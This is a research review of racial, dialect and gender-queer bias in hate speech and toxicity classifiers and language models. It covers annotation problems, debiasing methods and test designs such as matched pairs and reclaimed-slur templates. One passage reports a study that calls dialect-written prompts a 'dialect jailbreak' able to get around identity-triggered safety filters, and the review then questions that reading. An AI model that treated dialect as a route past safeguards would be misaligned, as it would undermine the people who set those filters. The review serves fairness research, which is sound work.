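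Persian still lost 13 points when every language supplied 2,000 posts, so unequal dataset sizes can't be the only cause. The full Persian training set had only 2,060 posts, so equal sampling removed very few of them, and the fall must have come mainly from adding the other languages. Bokaei and colleagues describe equal sampling as producing small gains or roughly unchanged scores for most of the less-resourced languages, which doesn't match these figures. One possible reason for the losses is that the datasets define hate differently. A single classifier then has to compromise between the definitions, and the compromise may fit Persian badly.

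Training on selected groups of languages, such as Urdu with Hindi and Bengali, gave better results. The published scores show an average gain of about 2.9 points over training on a language's own labels alone, although the paper's text gives 5.6. Bokaei and colleagues grouped languages that had already transferred well to each other, so the gain may be smaller for languages they haven't tested. Two smaller Google models showed similar patterns.

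Linguistic similarity was the best predictor of successful transfer among the factors Bokaei and colleagues measured, but the correlation was only 0.46. They also read correctly and incorrectly classified examples, and found that detection of open insults and death threats often transferred, even between unrelated languages. A version trained on Spanish recognised crude abuse of feminists in Chinese, but it missed a remark that used the story of an emperor ruined by his consort's family to belittle women. The version trained on Korean was better at catching such references. The Urdu version missed sarcasm in Bengali posts that the Bengali version caught.

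These examples are a small, hand-picked sample, and Bokaei and colleagues hypothesise that shared culture is the cause but do not measure its effect. If they are right, borrowed labels will protect a community mainly against the kinds of abuse that outsiders would also recognise.

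## Fine-tuning on labelled posts, and attempts to remove dialect bias

Fine-tuning could in principle repair a model trained on little African American English (AAE), because the model could learn from a few thousand correctly labelled AAE posts what ordinary speech in the dialect looks like. The two datasets researchers use most have nearly the opposite effect. Thomas Davidson and colleagues released one in 2017, with about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released the other in 2018, with about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

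Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, used a dialect classifier to sort the tweets in the Davidson and Founta datasets by dialect. In the Davidson dataset, annotators had labelled 98% of the AAE tweets as toxic (hateful, offensive or abusive), compared with 80% of the tweets in standard American English. In the Founta dataset, the shares were 84% and 26%, so dialect alone predicts most of the labels. Fine-tuning rewards correct predictions regardless of how a toxicity classifier makes them, so the classifier is likely to learn to treat AAE itself as a sign of abuse.

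### Where the imbalance comes from

Part of the bias comes from keyword searches. Davidson's team searched for tweets containing terms from the Hatebase list of slurs. Some of those terms are common in everyday AAE, including the form of the N-word that ends in "-a", and they appeared on Twitter far more often than most others on the list. As a result, about one in five tweets in the dataset is in AAE, but these tweets contain a listed term. Black users' tweets about homework or dinner were mostly left out. A classifier trained on such a dataset can therefore learn almost nothing about harmless AAE, even if the dataset contains plenty of AAE.

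Annotators also made mistakes. Halevy and colleagues found that annotators had labelled as toxic a tweet that began "Whatchu know bout livin in the ghetto" and joked about eating cottage cheese three times a day with a little barbecue sauce. Nearly half of the workers who labelled the Founta dataset were in Venezuela, and its creators didn't report whether the workers understood English well enough for the task.

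Annotators also usually saw only the text of a tweet. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", and the N-word can be a greeting between friends or an insult from a stranger. Without the author's profile or the conversation, even a careful annotator has to guess which meaning was intended.

### A gap without any pretrained model

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a classifier on each of five datasets, including the Davidson and Founta datasets. Each classifier was a logistic regression on words and short phrases. They deliberately left out pretrained word representations, so any bias in the classifiers must have come from the labelled tweets.

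"Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets" tested classifiers on tweets by users whose vocabulary consistently resembled that of Black neighbourhoods (Black-aligned) or white neighbourhoods (white-aligned). The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labelled 17.3% of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. The one trained on the Founta dataset labelled 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. Feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled one of the smaller datasets, but their knowledge of abuse evidently didn't guarantee knowledge of the dialect, since the classifier trained on it still labelled Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

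The test tweets were unlabelled, so these are not false positive rates, and the two groups may really differ in how often they use offensive language. To check this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, either the N-word ending in "-a" or "bitch". They report that the disparities mostly persisted but were generally smaller. For the two largest disparities, however, most of what persisted was a difference in which abusive category the classifier chose. The classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets put over 99% of tweets with either word into one of the two abusive categories, whichever group wrote them.

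This suggests that those classifiers were reacting to the word and flagged Black users more because they used it more. But the two words can't explain the whole gap. The Davidson classifier flagged about 22% of black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive, compared with 8% of white-aligned ones. Only about 4% of black-aligned tweets and 0.7% of white-aligned tweets contained either word, which accounts for roughly 3 points of the 14-point gap. Other, more innocuous features of AAE may account for some of the rest.

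### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a small neural network on each of the two main datasets and used labelled test tweets to count its mistakes by dialect. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly labelled 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the Founta dataset wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets as abusive. The Davidson classifier also missed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of such tweets in AAE.

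The 46.3% figure comes from a small sample. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson dataset in the same way and found only 49 AAE tweets in the test set that annotators hadn't labelled as toxic. However, Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so this test didn't rely on automatic dialect detection. On average, the classifier gave tweets by Black participants a 20.0% probability of being offensive, and tweets by white participants 13.5%.

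The measured rates probably understate the problem, because the test labels are biased too. Suppose 80 of 100 AAE tweets are harmless, and annotators mistakenly mark 50 of those as abusive. A classifier that flags the same 50 and 6 of the other 30 has a measured false positive rate of 20% (6 of 30), but its true rate is 70% (56 of 80).

Sap and colleagues tested how much the missing context mattered by having crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the text. A second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. A third was asked to think about the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone, compared with 33.1% for those shown the dialect and 30.1% for those asked to think about race.

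Adding one line to the screen changed many labels, which is strong evidence that they depend on how annotators imagine the author, but it doesn't prove that the new labels were better. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may have become more lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment had no ratings by AAE speakers to compare against, so there is no way to tell corrected mistakes from real insults that workers had decided to excuse.

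### Filtering and rebalancing the training tweets

New labels are expensive, so many researchers have tried to train a fairer classifier on existing ones. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared several debiasing methods by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on the Founta dataset.

One method trains RoBERTa together with a weak model that is given only the tweet's dialect. When the dialect alone is enough to predict the label, their combined prediction is already correct, so RoBERTa learns little from that tweet. After training, the researchers discard the weak model and keep RoBERTa, which should have learned to rely on other features of the tweet.

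The other methods remove two-thirds of the training tweets. AFLite discards tweets that very simple classifiers can label correctly, on the theory that they contain shortcuts. DataMaps tracks the model's confidence in each tweet's given label during training, then sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard. A harmless AAE tweet is likely to be hard, because the dialect leads the model towards the wrong label.

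| Training method | F1 for toxic tweets | False positive rate, AAE | Gap between Black and white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.33 | 16.8% | 5.4 points |
| With the dialect-only model | 92.26 | 16.1% | 5.1 points |
| Random third of the tweets | 92.18 | 16.7% | 5.0 points |
| AFLite | 91.94 | 16.8% | 4.3 points |
| Ambiguous third | 92.45 | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| Hard third | 92.61 | 13.7% | 5.3 points |
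| Easy third | 91.94 | 19.5% | 7.8 points |
| Corrected labels | 91.64 | 12.7% | 3.7 points |

The last column shows the difference between racial groups in the share of tweets flagged, measured on a separate collection whose authors had reported their race. Training on the hard third lowered the false positive rate by about three points and slightly improved F1, but hardly changed the gap between groups. AFLite narrowed that gap by a point but did not improve the false positive rate. Checking only one of these measures could have led to the wrong conclusion about either method.

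Accuracy fell much more when Zhou and colleagues based the weak model on swear words instead of dialect. RoBERTa's F1 dropped from 92.3 to 85.6, although the share of acceptable tweets with swear words that it wrongly flagged also fell, from 65% to 44%. Swearing predicts the labels in this dataset, so a classifier that ignores it misclassifies many more tweets.

Changing the mix of examples seems to work much better when the labels are right. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, studied filters that block unsafe prompts to image generators. One open-source filter wrongly blocked 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, but 32.4% of the same prompts in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English. A standard English prompt for a photo of an unmade bed with a laptop on it passed easily, but the filter blocked the AAE version, which included "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets".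 The researchers retrained a filter of the same design on equal amounts of standard English and five dialects, without increasing the total amount of data, and report that this removed the penalty for dialect. They also tried an algorithm that concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst, but most of the benefit came from showing the model all the groups equally often.

A language model wrote the dialect prompts by translating standard ones, and each translation kept the original's label. Annotators therefore could not mistake the dialect for abuse, a safeguard that moderation datasets lack. The test prompts came from the same translation process as the training prompts, so a filter could do well on them and still misclassify what people actually write. Still, the result supports adding correctly labelled harmless examples, as Twitter did when it retrained one of its classifiers.

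### Correcting the labels

The bottom row of the table shows the results when Zhou and colleagues changed the labels instead of the training method. They had GPT-3, an early large OpenAI model, rewrite in white-aligned English the 8,260 AAE tweets in the training data that annotators had marked as toxic. If a classifier labelled the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. For example, GPT-3 turned "That nigga needs anger management" into a sentence about "that guy", and the original's label changed.

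This relabelled 954 tweets, or 12%. The classifier trained on the new labels had the lowest false positive rate on AAE and the smallest gap between Black and white authors, and its F1 fell by only 0.7 points. That loss may not be real, since the test set still had the old labels and predictions that disagreed with them counted as errors. Zhou and colleagues concluded that correcting biased labels works better than trying to debias a model trained on them.

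The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment tests it only in a limited way because the corrections were synthetic. GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE, and a translation can lose an insult along with the dialect. The classifier that labelled the translations was itself trained on the same biased dataset or on translated tweets with that dataset's labels. When three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes, they agreed with 84% of them on average. If that rate holds for the rest, about 150 of the new labels were wrong.

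Part of the improvement also has a simpler explanation. The researchers only changed labels from toxic to harmless, and only on AAE tweets, so the new classifier would probably have flagged less AAE even if they had picked the 954 tweets at random. They didn't run that comparison or report whether the classifier now missed more real abuse in AAE. They warn against using the method in practice and recommend having AAE speakers or experts label the tweets, which would be a much better test of their conclusion.

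### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

Xia and colleagues tried to stop the classifier from using dialect by training it against an opponent. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to predict abuse, and a second classifier, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between two steps. First the adversary learns to recognise the dialect. Then the encoder and the abuse classifier learn together to minimise

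α × (error in predicting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's answer from 0.5)

An output of 0.5 means the adversary predicts the dialect no better than chance. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding the dialect.

With the Founta dataset, the share of acceptable AAE tweets wrongly labelled as abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the Davidson dataset, the rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That test set contained only 49 acceptable AAE tweets, so the rise amounts to about two tweets, too few to show that the method did harm. The study reports no rates for other dialects, so its results don't show how much of the gap remained.

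The encoder also never hid the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten points, and when training continued longer, the abuse classifier's accuracy collapsed. Annotators treated many of the words that identify AAE in these datasets as abusive, so the encoder can't discard information about dialect without also losing information about abuse.

Xia and colleagues used a small network with no language model pretraining. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, applied the same method to RoBERTa. On training data with the usual imbalance, it barely reduced the rate at which RoBERTa wrongly labelled AAE tweets as abusive, from 8.9% to 8.7%. They then removed white-aligned tweets until both dialects had the same number of tweets and the same mix of labels. On this balanced data, the rate fell from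 10.7% to 8.6%, while the rate for white-aligned tweets barely changed.

The apparent improvement did not extend to the "hateful" label, whose false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 4.4% for AAE tweets and from 2.3% to 5.8% for white-aligned ones. Some tweets may have moved from one harmful category to the other, which wouldn't help users if the platform removes both. When Iftimie and Zinn merged the two categories, the improvement disappeared.

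### A second opinion from a dialect model

Halevy and colleagues used dialect to decide which model should classify a tweet, instead of hiding the dialect. A general BERT classifier checks every tweet first. If it flags a tweet that a dialect classifier identifies as AAE, a specialised model makes the final decision. They built this model by continuing BERT's pretraining on unlabelled AAE tweets, then fine-tuning it on the AAE tweets in the labelled data.

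They tested the combination on the Davidson and Founta datasets and on two larger sets that they made by merging these with other datasets. The "toxic" set includes all kinds of abuse, and the "hate" set counts only hate speech as a violation.

| Dataset | False positive rate, AAE | False negative rate, AAE | Accuracy, all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% → 26.2% | 0.2% → 0.4% | 96.5% → 96.4% |
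| Founta | 22.9% → 18.3% | 0.1% → 1.6% | 94.3% → 94.3% |
| Merged, toxic | 30.0% → 27.7% | 0.8% → 1.6% | 91.5% → 91.4% |
| Merged, hate | 3.5% → 0.8% | 52.4% → 79.5% | 94.3% → 94.2% |

The false positive rates fell in every case with almost no loss of accuracy, but the design nearly guarantees a fall. The specialised model sees only tweets that the general model has already flagged, so it can cancel a flag but never add one. A model that cancelled flags at random would also reduce false positives. The improvements are also tiny in absolute terms. The Founta test set contained 17 acceptable AAE tweets, so a fall from 22.9% to 18.3% amounts to less than one tweet per run on average.

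More worryingly, the bottom row shows that the combined system missed nearly 80% of the AAE tweets labelled as hate speech, up from about half. Overall accuracy hardly changed because so few tweets were involved. Halevy and colleagues argue that some extra misses are a good sign, since the labels themselves may be biased. Their reading of the 17 AAE tweets that the system misclassified in one run partly supports this. They thought annotators had mislabelled five of the ten tweets it missed. But three were toxic, including one that told a Haitian to "neck yourself" and used racist and homophobic slurs. The general model had flagged that tweet, but the dialect classifier then mistook it for AAE and the specialised model did not flag it.

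Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that systems both over-flag harmless posts and miss abuse because they judge harm by how a message looks rather than by what it does. If they are right, making a system less sensitive to a dialect also leaves the dialect's speakers with less protection. The Haitian example fits this argument well.

### Learning the dialect as a second task

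Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, did the reverse of adversarial training. They trained DeBERTa to recognise both AAE and offensive posts, using a shared encoder with a separate output for each task. They reasoned that a model that represents the dialect clearly can more easily distinguish it from offence, much as an annotator can when they know the author speaks AAE.

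The experiments used about 45,000 posts from online communities that annotators had labelled for offensiveness and four related properties: whether the offence was intentional, whether the post was lewd, whether it targeted a group, and whether its author belonged to that group. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Tasks learned | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, other posts | F1 for offensive posts |
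|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 0.875 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 0.875 |
| Offensiveness and the four properties | 33.1% | 18.1% | 0.882 |
| All six tasks | 35.3% | 18.9% | 0.879 |

Learning to identify the dialect narrowed the gap from 18.2 points to 16.1 without lowering F1. Learning the four other properties instead narrowed it to 15.0 points, and adding the dialect task to those widened it again. For offensiveness, the other labels helped more than the dialect task, which Spliethöver and colleagues present as the source of greater fairness. Perhaps a model that has to predict whether an insult was intended, and who its target was, relies less on individual words.

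All four versions still wrongly flagged AAE posts nearly twice as often as other posts. The researchers had no human dialect labels, so they used another classifier's labels for both training and testing. They also assumed that the offensiveness labels were unbiased, which they acknowledge may be wrong for AAE.

### Larger models and paired tweets

Most of these studies used models far smaller than the ones platforms now prompt or fine-tune, and the newest research on dialect and fine-tuning tends to cover tasks related to moderation instead of moderation itself. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), for example, is about judgements of character. Three language models rated tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and aggression. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs, each with an original in AAE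 and a version in standard American English with the same meaning.

The models generally rated the AAE versions as less intelligent and articulate and as ruder and more aggressive. Putting both versions of a tweet in one prompt usually increased the difference. The researchers measured it as Cohen's *d*, the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, *d* rose by 52% on average. Moderation systems usually judge one post at a time, so the separate ratings, which usually showed less bias, are closer to normal practice. However, a system that ranks posts for human review might have to compare them.

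Kondapally and colleagues then tried counterfactual fine-tuning on the smallest of the three, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model to give both the AAE and standard English versions the score it had originally given the standard English one. This requires no human labels, but any mistake in the standard English score carries over to AAE.

When the model rated tweets separately, *d* shrank for half of the traits, including laziness and incoherence. It grew for others, including rudeness and aggression, the traits closest to what a moderation system looks for. When the model rated tweets side by side, bias shrank on rudeness and aggression but grew on eight of the twelve traits. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but its results section reports that both got worse. The method may be worth trying with a moderation label as the target,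 but this experiment gives little reason to expect uniform improvement.

Emotion recognition is somewhat closer to moderation, because a system that mistakes joy for anger may well mistake banter for abuse. Unlike any of the hate speech studies above, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used reference labels from annotators fluent in AAE. Judged by those labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of AAE texts, compared with 25% of texts in general American English. GPT-4o-mini missed joy at least 3.5 times as often in AAE. The study also reports that dialect-aware fine-tuning made models fairer on texts with many AAE features without causing major errors on other texts.

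### The gaps that remain

The table below gives published error rates for AAE and for the tweets or posts each study compared it with. Where a study tried a remedy, the rate before the arrow is from ordinary training and the rate after it is with the remedy.

| Study | Model and remedy | Dataset | Measure | AAE or Black authors | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Logistic regression, none | Davidson | Share of all tweets labelled offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
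| Sap and colleagues | Small neural network, none | Davidson | False positives, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Sap and colleagues | Small neural network, none | Founta | False positives, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Xia and colleagues | Small neural network, adversary | Founta | False positives, "abusive" | 20.9% → 17.7% | Not reported |
| Iftimie and Zinn | RoBERTa, adversary and balanced data | Founta | False positives, "abusive" | 10.7% → 8.6% | 4.9% → 4.7% |
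| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, corrected labels | Founta | False positives, "toxic" | 16.8% → 12.7% | Not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa, corrected labels | Founta, tested on authors of known race | Share of all tweets labelled toxic | 12.6% → 10.6% | 7.2% → 6.9% |
| Halevy and colleagues | BERT, second model for AAE | Merged, toxic | False positives, "toxic" | 30.0% → 27.7% | 4.6% → 5.2% |
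| Spliethöver and colleagues | DeBERTa, dialect as second task | Online community posts | False positives, "offensive" | 37.2% → 35.4% | 19.0% → 19.3% |

In every row with a comparison group, the rate for AAE tweets or Black authors is still higher than the comparison group's after the remedy. But an average of the rows would be meaningless. Some rates are shares of acceptable tweets, and others are shares of all tweets. "Offensive" is a much broader category than "abusive", and the studies use different confidence thresholds for classifying a tweet as AAE. Several studies also reuse the Founta dataset, so an average would count the same annotators' mistakes repeatedly.

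Differences in set-up can affect false positive rates more than the remedies do. Before any debiasing, classifiers trained on Founta tweets had false positive rates on AAE ranging from 8.9% to 26.0%, while the largest improvement from a remedy on that dataset was less than five points. Xia and colleagues used the same network design as Sap and colleagues, but their baseline rate was five points lower, perhaps because they had picked the version with the fewest false positives on a validation set. A remedy's effect can therefore only be judged against the baseline from the same study. The final rate of 17.7% that Xia and colleagues reported doesn't show that their method works less well than one that ended at 12.7%.

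## Tests of finished models on dialect, reclaimed slurs and less-resourced languages

A classifier that has learned its annotators' mistakes will do well on a test set that contains the same mistakes. To avoid this problem, researchers can build test posts that expose a particular kind of error and run them through a finished model, whatever data its developer used. The three main designs each hold something different constant.

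### Pairs, templates and functional tests

A matched pair, like those Kondapally and colleagues used, is two posts with the same meaning in different varieties of a language. The drummer's post could be paired with "My cousin plays those drums brilliantly, he's always amazing." A fair system should give both versions the same verdict. If it flags only one, at least one verdict is wrong, and the researcher knows this without asking anyone whether the posts break a rule. The pair alone doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and the method depends on an accurate translation.

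Templates are sentences with a gap. Researchers change only the word in the gap, or keep the whole post the same and change what they tell the model about its author. Changing the author information suits reclaimed slurs, because the right verdict can depend on the speaker, but someone has to judge each combination of post and author.

Functional tests, which each isolate one ability, were introduced to hate speech research in 2021 by Paul Röttger and colleagues. Their HateCheck is a collection of short English posts sorted by the skill they require. One test checks whether a system can tell hate speech from a post that quotes it to condemn it. Both kinds of post use much the same offensive words, so a system that reacts only to words will fail. Failing such a test is good evidence of a weakness, but passing is weaker evidence of ability because real posts are messier and often make sense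 only as part of a conversation.

### Higher scores for African American English

Much of the evidence on African American English (AAE) compares different texts in each dialect, not the same text in both. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran the toxicity classifier toxic-bert, a version of BERT fine-tuned on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the others. The average score for "identity hate" was almost nine times as high for AAE, although still only 0.046. The median toxicity score for AAE was about 0.05, so most AAE tweets scored low and a minority with high scores raised the average.

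As in Davidson and colleagues' test, the tweets were unlabelled and the two groups' tweets may have differed in content, so a higher average score doesn't prove a higher error rate. The same problem arises with the share of posts that a system flags, which depends on three quantities:

share flagged = *v* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *v*) × false positive rate

where *v* is the share of posts that really break the rules. Suppose a system flags 20% of AAE tweets and 10% of other tweets. If 5% of the tweets in each group break the rules and the system catches 80% of those, its false positive rates are about 17% and 6%, a serious bias. But the system would flag the same shares if its false positive rate were 5% for both groups and 20% of the AAE tweets broke the rules, compared with 7% of the others. Only sound human labels can distinguish the two cases, preferably from people who speak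 the dialect.

Ghimire also plots the share of tweets flagged at every threshold, which is almost always higher for AAE. Ghimire calls this share a "false positive rate" but acknowledges that this assumes all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

Matched pairs give clearer evidence. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open-source classifier Detoxify gives "I can't forget you" a toxicity score of 0.03 and "Cant fuhgit you" 0.76. Perspective gives them 0.04 and 0.24. Neither version contains an insult, so Detoxify's high score is a mistake. At a threshold of 0.7, Detoxify would flag the respelled version and Perspective would pass both. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the scores don't show how common it is.

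### Controlling for vocabulary and grammar

Resende and colleagues ran six tools on tweets, YouTube film reviews and interview transcripts. Three measure toxicity (Perspective, Detoxify and a version of Detoxify meant to be less biased), and three measure whether a text is positive or negative (Flair, VADER and TextBlob). The researchers counted how many expressions in each text appeared in *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE with more than 1,800 entries.

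They then used regression to estimate how these expressions affected the scores, holding constant other features of the text, including parts of speech and the numbers of swear words, sexual words and informal words. This partly deals with the objection that AAE tweets might score higher simply because they contain more swearing.

On Twitter, texts with more African American English (AAE) expressions still got higher toxicity scores from Perspective and the ordinary version of Detoxify. The coefficients were 0.22 and 0.18, compared with 0.86 and 0.95 for swear words. The version of Detoxify meant to be less biased showed no significant effect on tweets, but it did on the film reviews and interviews. The results hardly changed when the researchers excluded every text that contained a listed swear word.

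The main weakness is the dictionary. White speakers from Ohio used about 0.97 of its expressions per sentence in their interviews, and African American speakers used about 0.96. Many entries are probably ordinary words that have an additional meaning in AAE, and counting words doesn't distinguish between those meanings. The regression may therefore reflect the use of certain informal words more than the dialect as a whole.

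Resende and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score contained more AAE expressions in 187 of 243 pairs and fewer in 30. The split was much closer in the film reviews, where it contained more in 272 of 568 pairs and fewer in 209. A program selected the pairs using a fairly low similarity threshold, so many may have shared a subject without saying the same thing. Like Ghimire's study, this one used no toxicity labels, so it measures differences in scores rather than errors.

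### When the model infers race from dialect

A model may treat a group well when a text names the group but badly when only the way the text is written suggests it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues asked language models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models' hidden stereotypes about speakers of African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded in people.

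Developers often train language models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people prefer. Hofmann and colleagues found that this did not reduce prejudice against AAE and could even widen the gap between models' explicit statements about African Americans and their judgements of AAE speakers. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026). A moderation team that tests such a model only on sentences with words like "Black" could wrongly conclude that it is fair. But these findings concern judgements about speakers, and a model that judges a speaker negatively might still classify their post correctly.

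Haq and Saldías compared how models respond to a user's dialect and to a user's stated identity. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", or the same sentence with "White" or "Singaporean" in place of "Black". In others, the user gave no identity and wrote the instruction in AAE, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English.

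Gemma failed to complete the sentence an estimated 7.5 percentage points more often for users who said they were Black than for users who said they were white. The difference almost disappeared when users wrote in African American English instead of stating their race. Qwen never refused. The researchers call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that writing in dialect gets around safety filters that react to explicit identity terms.

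The paper's counts support a less dramatic explanation. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 refusals were outright refusals on policy grounds. Most of the others were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Stating any identity made evasions more common, so the fairest comparison for dialect is between the two versions with no stated identity. Gemma evaded slightly more requests in AAE (116) than in standard English (95). It evaded only 16 in Singlish, but each dialect was represented by a single instruction, so a small change of wording might have mattered as much as the dialect.

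The responses to AAE and Singlish also described people slightly more negatively than the responses to the Wikipedia text did. The experiment involved no moderation decisions, and all the sentences to be completed were in standard English.

### Reclaimed slurs and who is speaking

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built QueerReclaimLex, a dataset of reclaimed slurs, to test whether models can take the speaker's identity into account. They took tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their profiles and selected those that used a slur in a way that might not be hostile. They then replaced the slurs with gaps to make 109 templates, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another ___ coworker", and filled each gap with eight different words in turn, including "queer", "femboy" and "dyke".

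Six gender-queer annotators (the researchers' term for transgender and non-binary people) judged the resulting posts, two per post. They labelled every post twice, once as if a member of the group had written it and once as if an outsider had. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had. The definition of harm contributed to this difference, since it counted most offences, including the pejorative use of a slur, only when an outsider committed them. A platform that bans slurs regardless of who writes them would need different labels.

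The researchers tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three large language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. When the language models saw only the post, their F1 scores for finding harmful posts by group members were 0.30 to 0.36. Annotators judged only 18% of the posts that GPT-3.5 flagged to be harmful. The models also missed 36% to 68% of the harmful posts by outsiders.

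Part of this was unavoidable because a model that doesn't know the author can give only one verdict per post, so it can't be right about both authors when the labels differ. The results mainly show which kind of author the model's verdict suits. But a post can contain clues about its author. In one template, "us" in "some of us are actually really dumb" shows that the writer belongs to the group.

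The annotators agreed that 464 posts contained such clues, and the models' F1 scores on these were even lower, at most 0.24 with any prompt. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models do worst when the author clearly belongs to the group. However, F1 falls when harmful posts are rare, even if a model makes the same kinds of mistakes, and the published recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. We can use this number to estimate false positive rates, which are more informative.

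| Model | Post only | Author's identity stated | Identity and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57% (caught 14 of 15) | 35% (12 of 15) | 15% to 22% (11 of 15) |
| Llama 2 | 46% (13 of 15) | 46% (13 of 15) | 15% (11 of 15) |
| Mistral | 27% (11 of 15) | 11% (6 of 15) | 5% (5 of 15) |
| Detoxify | 45% (9 of 15) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perspective | 18% (7 of 15) | Not tested | Not tested |

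(GPT-3.5's last rate is a range because its published precision and F1 don't agree.)

Mistral got the highest F1, 0.24, when it wrongly flagged only about 5% of the harmless posts, so the low F1 scores make the models' treatment of group members look worse than it was. The rates in the first column are still very high. Given only the post, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts that clearly came from group members.

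Telling the models that a group member had written the post helped GPT-3.5 but made no difference to Llama 2. It led Mistral to flag fewer harmless posts but also to miss more harmful ones. Across all posts judged as if group members had written them, F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.39 for GPT-3.5 and hardly changed for the other two. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised F1 to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2, but lowered it to 0.30 for Mistral.

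The worked examples made GPT-3.5 better at judging posts by group members but worse at judging posts by outsiders. It caught 80% of outsiders' harmful posts with the author's identity stated, but only 53% with the examples. Llama 2's rate stayed at about 80%, so it was the only model that the examples improved on group members' posts without making it much worse on outsiders' posts.

The models also relied too much on the particular slur. When the prompt contained only the post, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators' labels. The models' share fell as the prompt gave more context.

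The templates came from tweets that Detoxify had rated highly toxic, so they are harder to classify than a random sample of posts with slurs, and the comparison is especially unfair to Detoxify. Some combinations of template and slur may also be things nobody would say. Platforms usually can't give a model reliable information about who wrote a post. Asking users to declare their gender or sexuality would create a privacy risk, and hostile users could lie. Clues in the post or the surrounding conversation are probably more useful, and the three language models in this experiment are much worse than current ones at interpreting them.

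### Four languages of Southeast Asia

HateCheck and its multilingual successor covered mostly well-resourced languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted their method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models helped translate 655 templates into each language, and native speakers corrected the translations. Local experts chose the target groups after consulting each country's laws. For example, the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam include people living with HIV.

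Three native speakers in each language then checked a large sample of the posts. The researchers kept only the posts that all three had given the intended label and found natural and clear without context. This makes the labels unusually reliable, but it also removes the ambiguous posts that cause much of the difficulty in real moderation.

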